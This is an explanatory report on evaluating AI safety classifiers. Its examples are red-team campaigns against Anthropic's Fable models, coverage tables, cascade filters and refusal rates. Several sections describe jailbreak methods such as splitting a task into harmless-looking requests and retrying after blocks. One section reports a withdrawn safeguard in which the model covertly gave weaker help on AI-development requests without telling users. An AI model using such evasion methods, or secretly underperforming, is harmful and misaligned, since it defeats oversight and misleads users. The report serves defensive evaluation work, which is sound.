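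The rule's more serious weakness is that it assumes future attempts have the same chance of success as the ones in the test. If one attacker in 500 has the skill to break a guardrail, and the developer recruits 100 testers at random, there is about an 82% chance that none of them has that skill. In that case, they could send a million queries without success, and the rule of three would put the success rate below three in a million. A skilled attacker who arrives later might succeed on almost every request, and so might anyone who copies the method.

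In Franco's automated tests, the 95% interval for the success rate of fixed attacks on Fable 5 is only about 0.02% to 0.06%. Adaptive tree search succeeded on 5.0% of requests to the same model. The interval was accurate for fixed attacks, but using it to forecast adaptive attacks would have underestimated their success rate by a factor of about a hundred.

### Testing Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic's target was for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It did not expect them to be perfect, and it planned to update the defences quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

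Most of the testers worked on a shared set of realistic tasks, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. Many attacked Claude Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks, none universal |
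| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Two efforts of about five days | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 | Not given | No task completed |
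| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single-turn request answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some multi-step actions |

Both successes in the public bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed an approach tailored to the task. But the testers had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the guardrail blocked them. In the private bounty, identity checks and a short schedule further limited the number of attempts.

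Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 trained without refusals, could retry after being blocked and split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its ordinary safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. The high scores on the older models show that the attacker was competent and the tasks were feasible, so the 5% result means much more than it would from an attacker that had never succeeded.

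Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. But the private bounty had no successes in 2,000 submissions. Some of the difference may come from the ability to go back after a block, which real attackers often have.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made the fastest progress. Within a few hours, it developed a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it had extended the jailbreak to agents, sometimes getting the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. It could not reliably get the model to finish a long task, but was working on changes that might make this possible.

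The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models. The results were interim, the testing period was short, and the team had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks, which they hadn't attacked in this way before. Some of the two days presumably went into building reusable tools, so a later team that had them might need less time to break an equally strong guardrail.

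The unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on single questions of a similar kind, and Fable 5 answered none of the questions. The partner rated these safeguards the most robust it had tested. The institute found a working method in only a few hours because its testers could develop a new attack for this guardrail. A developer who saw only the partner's result could have concluded that single questions were safe.

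Trajectory Labs, a testing company, developed its successful browser attack against an earlier version of the safeguards, then took five days to adapt it to the launch version. Those five days measure how long the update delayed an attacker who already had a working method. Someone starting from scratch would probably have needed longer. The company spent about five more days on a published jailbreaking technique, which produced answers to some individual questions but no universal jailbreak.

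Whether Fable 5 met the target of "several days" depends on what counts as a break. The guardrail lasted only hours if a break means useful answers to single questions, but it had held through the two to three days the institute had spent testing it if a break means reliable help with whole attacks. The institute had not finished testing when Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic had to respond to a bypass reported after launch. The target would have been easier to check if Anthropic had specified a number of days and what result would count as failure.

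### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic counted jailbreaks and also judged them by four properties: how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak of critical severity would score badly on all four, and Anthropic found none.

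Anthropic also revised its automated attack test. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and adopted a newer model to detect false successes. It then ran the new version eight times on each of four models, including Fable 5, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor. It had to rerun the older models because scores on the new tasks can't be compared with the earlier 5% result.

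Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, but the number that really count is open to argument:

- In one, the model found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows.
- In six, the testers split the task into harmless-looking requests but never got a working exploit.
- In four, they split the task in the same way and got a working exploit with help from a less capable model.

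Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 alone had produced no working attack from start to finish and that the testers had found no universal jailbreak. The same 74 hours could therefore yield a count of 11, ten, four or zero, depending on what is counted. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. Testers could check this by giving a weaker model the same tasks and hours on its own. If it failed, the four sessions would be evidence that Fable 5.1 had given an attacker real help.

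Two other companies found less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on a wide range of red-teaming methods. On 24 samples of vulnerable code, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify weaknesses, which the policy permits, but not to write a working exploit. It also sought answers to 100 harmful questions and got no useful ones, and to 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses and got two. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% for that attacker.

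The robustness results Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 include no test by the UK institute, the kind of tester that had made the quickest progress against Fable 5. The results are good evidence that Fable 5.1 is no easier to attack with familiar methods, but weaker evidence about how it would hold up against a determined expert team.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, launched in November, as strong. The Fable 5.1 results don't automatically apply to Fable 5.2, because Fable 5.1's cybersecurity guardrail begins with an activation probe, which Anthropic has to retrain for each new model.

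A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests for most of the leading developers, Xander Davies reported an $R^2$ of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which means capability scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed improvements mainly to investment in safeguards.

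### Deciding when to stop

Davies's team also found jailbreaks in every leading model they had tested by then, although finding them took more effort than before. A developer that kept testing until nobody could find a jailbreak might never launch its model. A workable stopping rule has to specify how much effort a jailbreak should require and from which attackers.

The unit to count is then the expert team. If $n$ teams each attack for the full target time and all fail, the share of similar teams that would succeed is probably below

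$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. For five teams, this is 45%. It takes 29 teams to bring the limit below 10%, and few developers could hire that many. A handful of failed expert attacks is therefore weak statistical evidence, however many thousands of queries the teams sent. One success within the target time is much more informative, because it proves that at least one team can do it.

Developers can hire only a few expert teams, so they need to check that those teams are good. They can first have each team attack an older guardrail with known weaknesses. If a team can't break the old guardrail, its failure to break the new one is weak evidence that the new one is secure. A public bounty can also help identify the strongest testers, whom the developer can then pay to continue. When few people were making progress in the private bounty for Fable 5, Anthropic continued it as hourly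 paid work, partly to keep testers engaged. Expert teams should have the tools a serious attacker would have, including automation and the ability to go back and try again after a block.

The target time also needs updating. Davies emphasised that attackers improve as defences do, so three days of expert work may achieve more in 2026 than it did in 2025. The same guardrail might therefore meet the target one year and fail it later.

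Developers can also track whether testers are still finding new kinds of weakness. Suppose a campaign produces 40 successful attacks, and reviewers sort them into 12 kinds, six of which appeared only once. A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind as

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{successful attacks}} = \frac{6}{40} = 15\%$$

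That is a good reason to continue. If testers later had 100 successful attacks, and only one kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 1%. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the attacks into kinds, so they should settle the categories before they look at the totals. The method doesn't work for a campaign with only one or two successes, like the one against Anthropic's production system.

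A team may also stop finding new weaknesses because it has run out of ideas. Bringing in a fresh team is the best check. If team A finds 10 kinds of weakness, team B finds eight and four are the same, the estimated total is

$$\frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

The teams have found 14 weaknesses between them, so about six remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

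After a developer fixes a weakness, earlier failed attacks are harder to count as evidence, because they were made against a different system and the retrained classifier may have new gaps. The developer should at least give the team that found the weakness time to adapt its attack. If Anthropic had retested the browser attack on Fable 5's safeguards for only a day or two after changing them, it would probably have concluded that the attack no longer worked.

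## Does the guardrail's policy cover the right things?

Red-teamers usually attack targets that the developer picked from its own policy, such as the eight weapons requests in Anthropic's recent campaigns. These campaigns are good at finding content that the policy covers but the classifier misclassifies. They can easily miss a harm the policy omits, because it isn't among the targets and testers earn nothing for finding it. To find omissions, reviewers have to go through the policy topic by topic with people who know the field.

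### Telling the failures apart

When a harmful exchange gets past the guardrail, a reviewer can show the exchange and the policy to several experts without revealing the classifier's score. If the experts agree that the policy forbids the exchange, the classifier made a mistake, and more training or a lower threshold may fix it. If they agree that the policy permits it, the developer has to change the policy before retraining the classifier, because the exchange would still count as harmless under the current one. If they disagree, the policy is ambiguous.

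Trajectory Labs' attacks on Fable 5.1 show how hard it can be to decide what a policy should cover. Testers split a task into harmless-looking requests. According to Anthropic, they never revealed the target or the overall aim to the model, and the safeguards blocked requests that did state the aim. The classifiers had therefore applied the policy correctly, and a recall test would record no misses. Whether the policy should cover a series of requests as a whole remains an open question. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't connect requests spread over several.

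A classifier can also miss something it was meant to block without the miss being dangerous. After Fable 5's launch, someone reported a bypass that Anthropic didn't consider dangerous. Anthropic judged it a borderline case, involving only routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked out of caution.

### How rules become labels

Most safety classifiers learn the policy only from examples that people or language models have labelled, so any confusion in the policy's text carries over into the labels.

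In August 2026, Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards, starting with the classifier's constitution, its written description of forbidden and allowed content. It described benign uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends) while allowing more benign requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that biology blocks fell by about 85%, with virology and toxicology still barred. The check on harmful requests was essential because a classifier that had stopped working could also produce a fall that large.

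For cybersecurity, Anthropic started from a collection of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible. If the starting collection has few examples of a forbidden topic, the later steps may not add more, since they mostly change how the forbidden content is disguised.

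An ambiguous rule does a particular kind of damage. Suppose labellers read the same rule differently, and 60% of them mark a certain kind of request as forbidden. For requests of that kind, the usual training penalty for a classifier that gives probability $p$ is, on average,

$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. The classifier learns to reproduce the disagreement, and more examples labelled in the same way only make it reproduce the disagreement more exactly. Individual scores will scatter around 0.6 according to wording. If the threshold is also near 0.6, two people who ask for the same thing may get different results. If the operator later raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false positives, nearly all requests of this kind get through, although nobody decided to allow them.

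Ambiguity also affects test scores. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its outside classifiers on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of these answers discouraged drug use. Anthropic graded strictly by design and counted them as harmful, but a public health worker might have graded some of them as correct.

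### Fable 5's cybersecurity policy

The policy that Anthropic published for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in July 2026 is unusually detailed, with 39 entries in five groups.

| Group | Entries | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 9 | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | 9 | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security assessments of payment networks | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
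| Low-risk dual use | 3 | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | 14 | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, education | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |
| Out of scope | 4 | Scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping | Leave to other classifiers, or allow |

Anthropic separates the top two groups by asking who benefits. Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders, though defenders use some of it, such as techniques for evading detection. Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier can't establish from the conversation. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for the general public and refers professionals to a verification programme for other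 models. A tester has to know which kind of account a test case comes from before deciding the right verdict.

Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests and block many others, so no single request has a right verdict. Testers can measure the share of these requests that the classifier blocks, but they can't count any one block as an error.

The hardest entry to label is probably "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. A labeller can't tell from the exchange whether a flaw qualifies, so someone would have to give the same code to other models and see whether they found it. The answer also changes as other models improve, so a correct label from July could be wrong by December. Anthropic makes a similar point about jailbreaks, using the software flaw Log4Shell as an example. Under its proposed severity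 scale, a jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Some requests fit more than one entry. For example, the policy prohibits an email that imitates a company's login page notice if it delivers malware. If the email only tricks people into giving up their passwords, it could count as credential theft, which is high-risk dual use, or as social engineering without malware, which is out of scope. If the company wants it for a staff exercise, it could count as security awareness training, which is benign. The text of the email might be identical in the last three cases. Programs that steal cryptocurrency also fit more than one entry, since the policy prohibits malware that steals information but lists "wallet stealing" as out of scope.

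The July policy has no entry for some kinds of work, such as rebuilding ordinary software from its compiled form (the version a computer runs, which people can't easily read). In the coding test ProgramBench, a model does this with the help of the program's documentation. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the test because the task falls in a category that the cyber classifiers block. The closest entry in the policy is reverse engineering of malware, which is classed as benign, so a programmer who had lost the source code of an old program couldn't predict from the policy whether Fable 5 would help.

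The list of out-of-scope topics doesn't show which ones other classifiers block, so each team could assume that another team's classifier handles a topic. Testers can check coverage through Anthropic's API, which returns a refusal category when a classifier blocks a request. If a request about a serious scam gets an ordinary answer, either no classifier covers that kind of scam or the responsible one missed it.

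### Building a coverage table

A reviewer can turn a policy like this into a table with at least one row for each entry, plus rows for overlaps between entries. In this invented example, the reviewer wrote 60 versions of each request and asked five experts whether the policy required a block.

| Group | Test case | Intended verdict | Versions blocked | Experts who would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
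| Prohibited | Improve a piece of ransomware | Block | 60 of 60 | 5 of 5 |
| Prohibited | Disrupt a water plant through its control system | Block | 41 of 60 | 5 of 5 |
| High-risk dual use | Break into a client's network with permission | Block | 58 of 60 | 5 of 5 |
| Benign | Explain how a captured virus works | Allow | 9 of 60 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlap | Write a fake login notice for staff training | Not settled | 27 of 60 | 3 of 5 |
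| Not listed | Rebuild a lost program from its compiled form | Not settled | 52 of 60 | 2 of 5 |

The classifier is clearly at fault on the water plant requests, because the experts all agree they should be blocked and it still lets a third of them through. Retraining it on the fake login notice would be premature, since the experts disagree about what it should learn. The policy team needs to settle that case first. They might decide that anyone may write a training email but not build the page that collects the passwords.

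The experts should also say, separately, whether they would want the request blocked. All five might agree that the policy requires blocking authorised penetration testing and still think the policy is wrong. A reviewer who asked only one question would confuse the experts' reading of the rule with their opinion of it.

Raw agreement can look better than it is when most cases have the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

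$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two experts agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each expert would block 80% of cases, they would agree by chance on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Agreement on 90% of cases then gives a kappa of only 0.69. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reported a kappa of 0.786 among three people who used a published safety policy to label answers to jailbreaks. That is good agreement, but we can't expect a classifier to match labels much more closely than trained people match each other.

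The number of test cases in each row also matters. If a guardrail catches all 60 requests it should block in a row, the rule of three puts its likely miss rate there below 5%. Testing all 18 prohibited and high-risk entries this way takes 1,080 cases. An overall recall of 98% would mean 22 misses, and if they all fell in one row, recall there would be only 63%. A reviewer therefore needs the result for every row, especially those with unusual vocabulary.

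A table built from the policy can repeat the policy's omissions. Reviewers can look for missing rows in other people's lists, in reports of real incidents, and in a sample of the service's own traffic that fits no existing row. They should also add rows whenever the product gains a new ability. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its tests for influence operations with 16 scenarios, adding cases where manipulation looks like ordinary work, such as classifying posts or editing text. It also began to count partial help as harmful. A lower score on the new tests could come from the wider coverage or the stricter grading, even if the model hadn't changed.

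### Fable 5.1's coverage tests

Anthropic published three coverage tests of the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1. Together they check whether the classifiers block and allow the right things.

To test harm coverage, Anthropic measured the share of examples from the prohibited and high-risk groups that the classifiers flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers saturated the test, reaching the top of its scale. This is good evidence that they recognise undisguised examples of the listed harms. But a saturated test can't show whether a later version is better, and because its examples come from categories the policy already names, it can't show whether the policy leaves any harms out.

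The vulnerability-finding test reflects a change in the rule, which now allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form that programmers write, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This distinction is much easier to apply than "high-uplift" because the classifier can detect which kind of code it is given. It is also cruder, because some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons and an attacker can get the source code of any open-source project.

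Anthropic used its monitoring probes to collect examples of vulnerability finding from real traffic, and had a language model grade them. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5 did. Part of that improvement comes from the new rule, because blocking a search of source code for a very obscure flaw counted as correct in July but now counts as a false positive. To learn how much the classifier itself improved, Anthropic would need to score both versions under the same rule.

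The way Anthropic collected the examples could also hide some misses. If a probe doesn't flag a request as vulnerability finding, that request can't enter a sample drawn from requests the probe flagged. Adding requests written by experts would reduce this problem.

For the third test, on secure and defensive coding, Anthropic sampled general cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and a language model picked out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, as expected from its wider safety margin. Using the older models' traffic was sensible because people whom Fable 5 repeatedly blocked may have stopped asking it for such help, which would leave fewer wrongly blocked requests in its own traffic.

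None of these tests covers the out-of-scope topics, and a score for a whole session may not show when the block came. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on it, but only after 27 turns on average. The early turns may have looked like debugging, which the policy allows. A coverage table for agents should therefore record how much of the task the model had finished when the guardrail intervened.

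### When the first stage is a topic filter

A cascade can enforce a narrower policy than the one its developer wrote. If its first stage is a topic filter, the guardrail can enforce the policy only on text that the filter classifies as on-topic.

Anthropic's probe escalates traffic that it flags as "suspicious", according to the Fable 5 system card, or as "cyber related", according to the Fable 5.1 card. This may be only a change of wording, but the two designs would miss different requests. A filter for suspicious traffic tends to miss harmful requests that look innocent, while a topic filter tends to miss those that seem to be about something else.

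Several entries in the cyber policy could look like other topics. Someone planning to sabotage a water plant might ask about pumps and valves, and someone attacking a payment network might use the language of banking. Suppose the filter escalates 99% of malware requests but only 70% of requests about industrial equipment, and the second stage catches 95% of whatever it receives. Recall is then

$$0.99 \times 0.95 = 94\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.70 \times 0.95 = 66.5\%$$

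The written policy prohibits both, but the guardrail lets through a third of the industrial requests. Testing the second stage alone would give 95% for both. OpenAI's biology monitor also begins with a topic check, so it has the same risk.

Reviewers can find cases that never reach the second stage by adding a column to the coverage table that records whether the first stage escalated each case. They need to fill it in again whenever the policy grows. For example, if a developer adds a rule about medical devices but retrains only the second stage, the rule has no effect on conversations that the first stage classifies as medical and doesn't escalate.

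### Classifiers that read the policy

Some newer classifiers take the written policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model built for this. CourtGuard, the system from Suleymanov and colleagues, instead uses ordinary language models arranged like a trial.

CourtGuard first searches the policy documents for the passages most similar to the answer under review. One model then generates arguments that the answer breaks the rules or could cause harm, and another generates arguments in its defense. After two rounds, a third model scores the answer from 1 to 3 both for how badly it breaks the rules and for how much practical danger it poses. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

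This scoring limits how much the written policy affects the verdict. An answer that clearly breaks a rule but poses little danger scores $3 + 1 = 4$, which is only borderline. If a bank forbids its chatbot to discuss competitors, CourtGuard might never rate a violation unsafe, even if the rule is clearly written.

To test whether CourtGuard could follow a new policy, the team replaced its safety rules with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and had it classify 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It got 90% right, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 86% for the general model gpt-oss-20b. With only 100 edits, that four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Language models have probably also seen Wikipedia's policy in training, so they might do well without relying on the text they are given. A stricter test would reverse a single rule and check that only the verdicts governed by that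 rule change.

A legal expert agreed with CourtGuard's results in 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases (93.9%). The expert reviewed the system's reasoning as well as its verdict, and reading a plausible argument may make people more inclined to accept its conclusion. Asking the expert to decide each case first would have given stronger evidence.

The team's other results show how much accuracy depends on the policy text. CourtGuard judged 14 more of 300 jailbreak cases correctly (a gain of 4.7 percentage points) when it had two policy documents instead of one, presumably because the second covered harms that the first left out. Gpt-oss-safeguard was 92% accurate on answers that people had labelled under the same policy it was using, but averaged 82% over eight other test sets. Those sets differ in both difficulty and labelling rules, so the policy mismatch may explain only part of the gap.

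CourtGuard's verdicts also differed from some labels in existing test sets. In one set, an answer recommending cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes was labelled safe, although it broke the policy's rule against harmful false information. Reviewers can find bad labels with little effort by checking disagreements like this. They should also read a sample of the cases where the label and the classifier agree, because both can be wrong in the same way.

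A guardrail whose policy can be changed without retraining still needs retesting after each change. Suppose a health company that refuses all medical questions decides to allow general advice on wellness but not diagnosis. It could run 500 saved questions under the old and new policies. If 100 are about wellness, those should change from blocked to allowed, and the results for the other 400 should stay the same. If 12 diagnosis questions also become allowed, the new wording is too loose.

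The company would also need to check parts of the system that don't read the policy text, such as a first-stage probe trained on the old policy. In a system like CourtGuard, editing a document can also change which passages the search finds, and an exception has no effect if the search doesn't find it. The team also found that smaller models sometimes fail to give a verdict in the required format. The operator has to decide whether to block or allow those exchanges, and the policy document probably doesn't cover that choice.

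### Which defence covers which threat

Coverage can also look complete because one defence happens to hide a gap in another. Maiorano (2026) measured this in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, using a list of ten major risks to language model applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. He built small imitation chatbots with different defences, ran the same 17 test attacks on each, and counted the signs of weakness.

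| Risk | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Usage limits do nothing about jailbreaks or leaks, although they can appear to stop them in testing. In Maiorano's test, one limit allowed only five requests a second, and the test program sent its attacks faster than that, so the chatbot rejected many of them before they could work. When Maiorano slowed the attacks down, the chatbot with only usage limits blocked none of 60 attack prompts. An operator who later raised the limit for heavy users would unknowingly expose the leaks again.

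The phrase filter's zeros are also misleading. The filter looked for eight patterns and blocked only four of 20 prompts in a broader jailbreak set. It blocked five of 100 versions of those prompts that a language model had reworded. A coverage table with one familiar example in each row would have shown full protection.

Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and found the same block rates as for the phrase filter. He concluded that the model's own training added nothing measurable. But he counted a reply as blocked only if it contained a particular refusal phrase or an error code, so he may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

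The study tested deliberately simple defences on imitation chatbots, so its numbers don't carry over to commercial guardrails. Reviewers can still use its method of switching defences on one at a time to record which one is responsible for each row of a coverage table. The study covers only five of the ten OWASP risks. The others include poisoned training data and compromised software components, which a classifier that watches conversations can't prevent, so a guardrail alone can't cover the whole list.

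### The safeguard that users couldn't see

A policy must also specify what happens after a classifier flags something. Anthropic says it got this wrong when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against using the model to develop advanced AI models. The company worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The safeguard covered a narrow set of targets, such as systems for training very large models and the design of AI chips.

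Fable 5 notified users when it handed a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model. For AI development requests, it would give less effective help without telling them. Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic listed methods for doing this, such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

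Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it told *Wired* in a statement quoted by Willison. Fable 5 now hands these requests to an Opus model and notifies the user, or blocks them and gives a reason if they come through the API.

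Better classifier tests would not have prevented this, because users objected to the secrecy and would have done so even if the classifier had made no mistakes. Mistakes would have made the problem worse, though. 0.03% of a million exchanges is 300, and a user whose harmless question was among them would have received a poor answer with no reason to report it. Outside testers would have had trouble telling the safeguard from an ordinary model error. Anthropic had also put coverage ahead of precision in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner, which made wrongly flagged questions more likely.

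Before launch, Anthropic examined at least the hidden safeguard's effect on the model. Early versions had caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress, so the company monitored for signs of distress and interviewed versions of the model about the plan. By launch, it considered the main concerns resolved. If it had shown a few outside AI researchers a coverage table with a column for what the user sees, they would probably have raised the complaint that came within a day of release.

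The change affected only how the safeguard acts. Fable 5 still restricts the same subject, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

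## What does the guardrail do to ordinary traffic?

Most people a guardrail blocks have asked for nothing forbidden. This happens even with a very accurate classifier, because forbidden requests are so rare. Developers can measure the overall share of blocked requests before launch by running the guardrail on real traffic, but even when that share is low, a few groups of users can be blocked constantly.

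### Rare requests and mistaken blocks

Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are forbidden, and an operator is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier. The numbers are invented.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Forbidden exchanges blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 14% | 1.9% |

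Even at the higher threshold, about six of every seven blocks are mistaken. The lower threshold catches 15 more forbidden exchanges but also blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra catch. An operator might accept that ratio to keep a model from helping with a biological weapon, but probably not to stop someone cheating at a game.

The share of blocks that are correct is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of traffic that is forbidden, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, then

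$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

For half the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate $F$ must be about as low as $\pi R$. With 80% recall in this example, that is 0.008%, about a sixth of the lower rate in the table.

Precision also changes with the traffic. If an attacker sent another thousand forbidden requests and the higher threshold still caught 80% of them, precision would rise from 14% to 64% even though the classifier was the same. An operator who sees precision rise should check for an attack before concluding that the classifier has improved.

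A low rate per exchange can still add up over a long session. If each harmless exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a block, the chance of at least one block in $n$ exchanges is

$$1 - (1-0.0005)^n$$

which is 1% for 20 exchanges and 4.9% for 100. Real blocks tend to cluster, because a user's exchanges often share a subject, so some long sessions will have many and most will have none.

### Running the guardrail in shadow

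A shadow deployment, in which the guardrail judges real traffic without affecting it, has five steps:

1. The service answers users as usual and sends a copy of each exchange to the guardrail. A linear probe also needs the model's activations, so it has to run alongside the live model, unless the developer processes the saved text with the model again.
2. The guardrail logs every score and verdict, and how long each check took.
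3. The operator calculates the escalation rate and the refusal rate, both overall and for each language, product and large customer.
4. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged exchanges to find out how many were mistakes.
5. The operator adjusts the thresholds, repeats the trial if necessary, and then turns on blocking, perhaps for a small share of users at first.

Because the log contains scores, the operator can calculate what effect other thresholds would have had. For the first stage of a cascade, the operator can simulate only thresholds that escalate less traffic, because the second stage has scored only what the first stage escalated.

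Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the whole system flagged about 500. The team did not report how many of those flags were mistakes.

Reviewers could estimate this from a fairly small sample. Suppose they read 200 flagged exchanges and judged 20 of them forbidden. Precision would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 15%, and the false positive rate would be between about 0.043% and 0.047%. The estimate of precision is rough, but the false positive rate varies little because most flags are mistakes anywhere in that range.

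A shadow deployment can't show how people react to being blocked. Some will rephrase and trigger the guardrail again, and others will stop using the service. Conversations also continue where a live guardrail would have interrupted them, so one harmless discussion of a sensitive subject might produce a dozen flags. Counting affected conversations and users as well as exchanges helps account for these repeats. The month may matter too, since December probably has less university and office traffic than October.

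Finding false positives also means keeping conversations that people might prefer deleted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to identify false positives. Some outside evaluators then withheld their private test prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

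### The refusal rates of Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues give a refusal rate on production traffic for each system they built.

| System | Traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 500 |

The production system uses an eighth of the compute of the two-stage cascade but refuses 39% more traffic. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if each figure comes from at least a million exchanges. With a million each, the gap would be 140 refusals, almost five times the expected random variation. The probe may be responsible, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did in the team's tests and contributes slightly more than half of the final score.

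Differences in traffic could also explain the gap. The systems guarded different Claude models at different times, and people may use a new model for different work. The team says the rates come from the first week after deployment, but the production system's 0.05% is also the figure from its month in shadow deployment. Running both systems in shadow on the same traffic would show which one refuses more.

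The paper's headline comparison is between its 0.05% and the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, a reduction of 87%. The reduction is only 32% when measured against the team's own version of the last-generation system.

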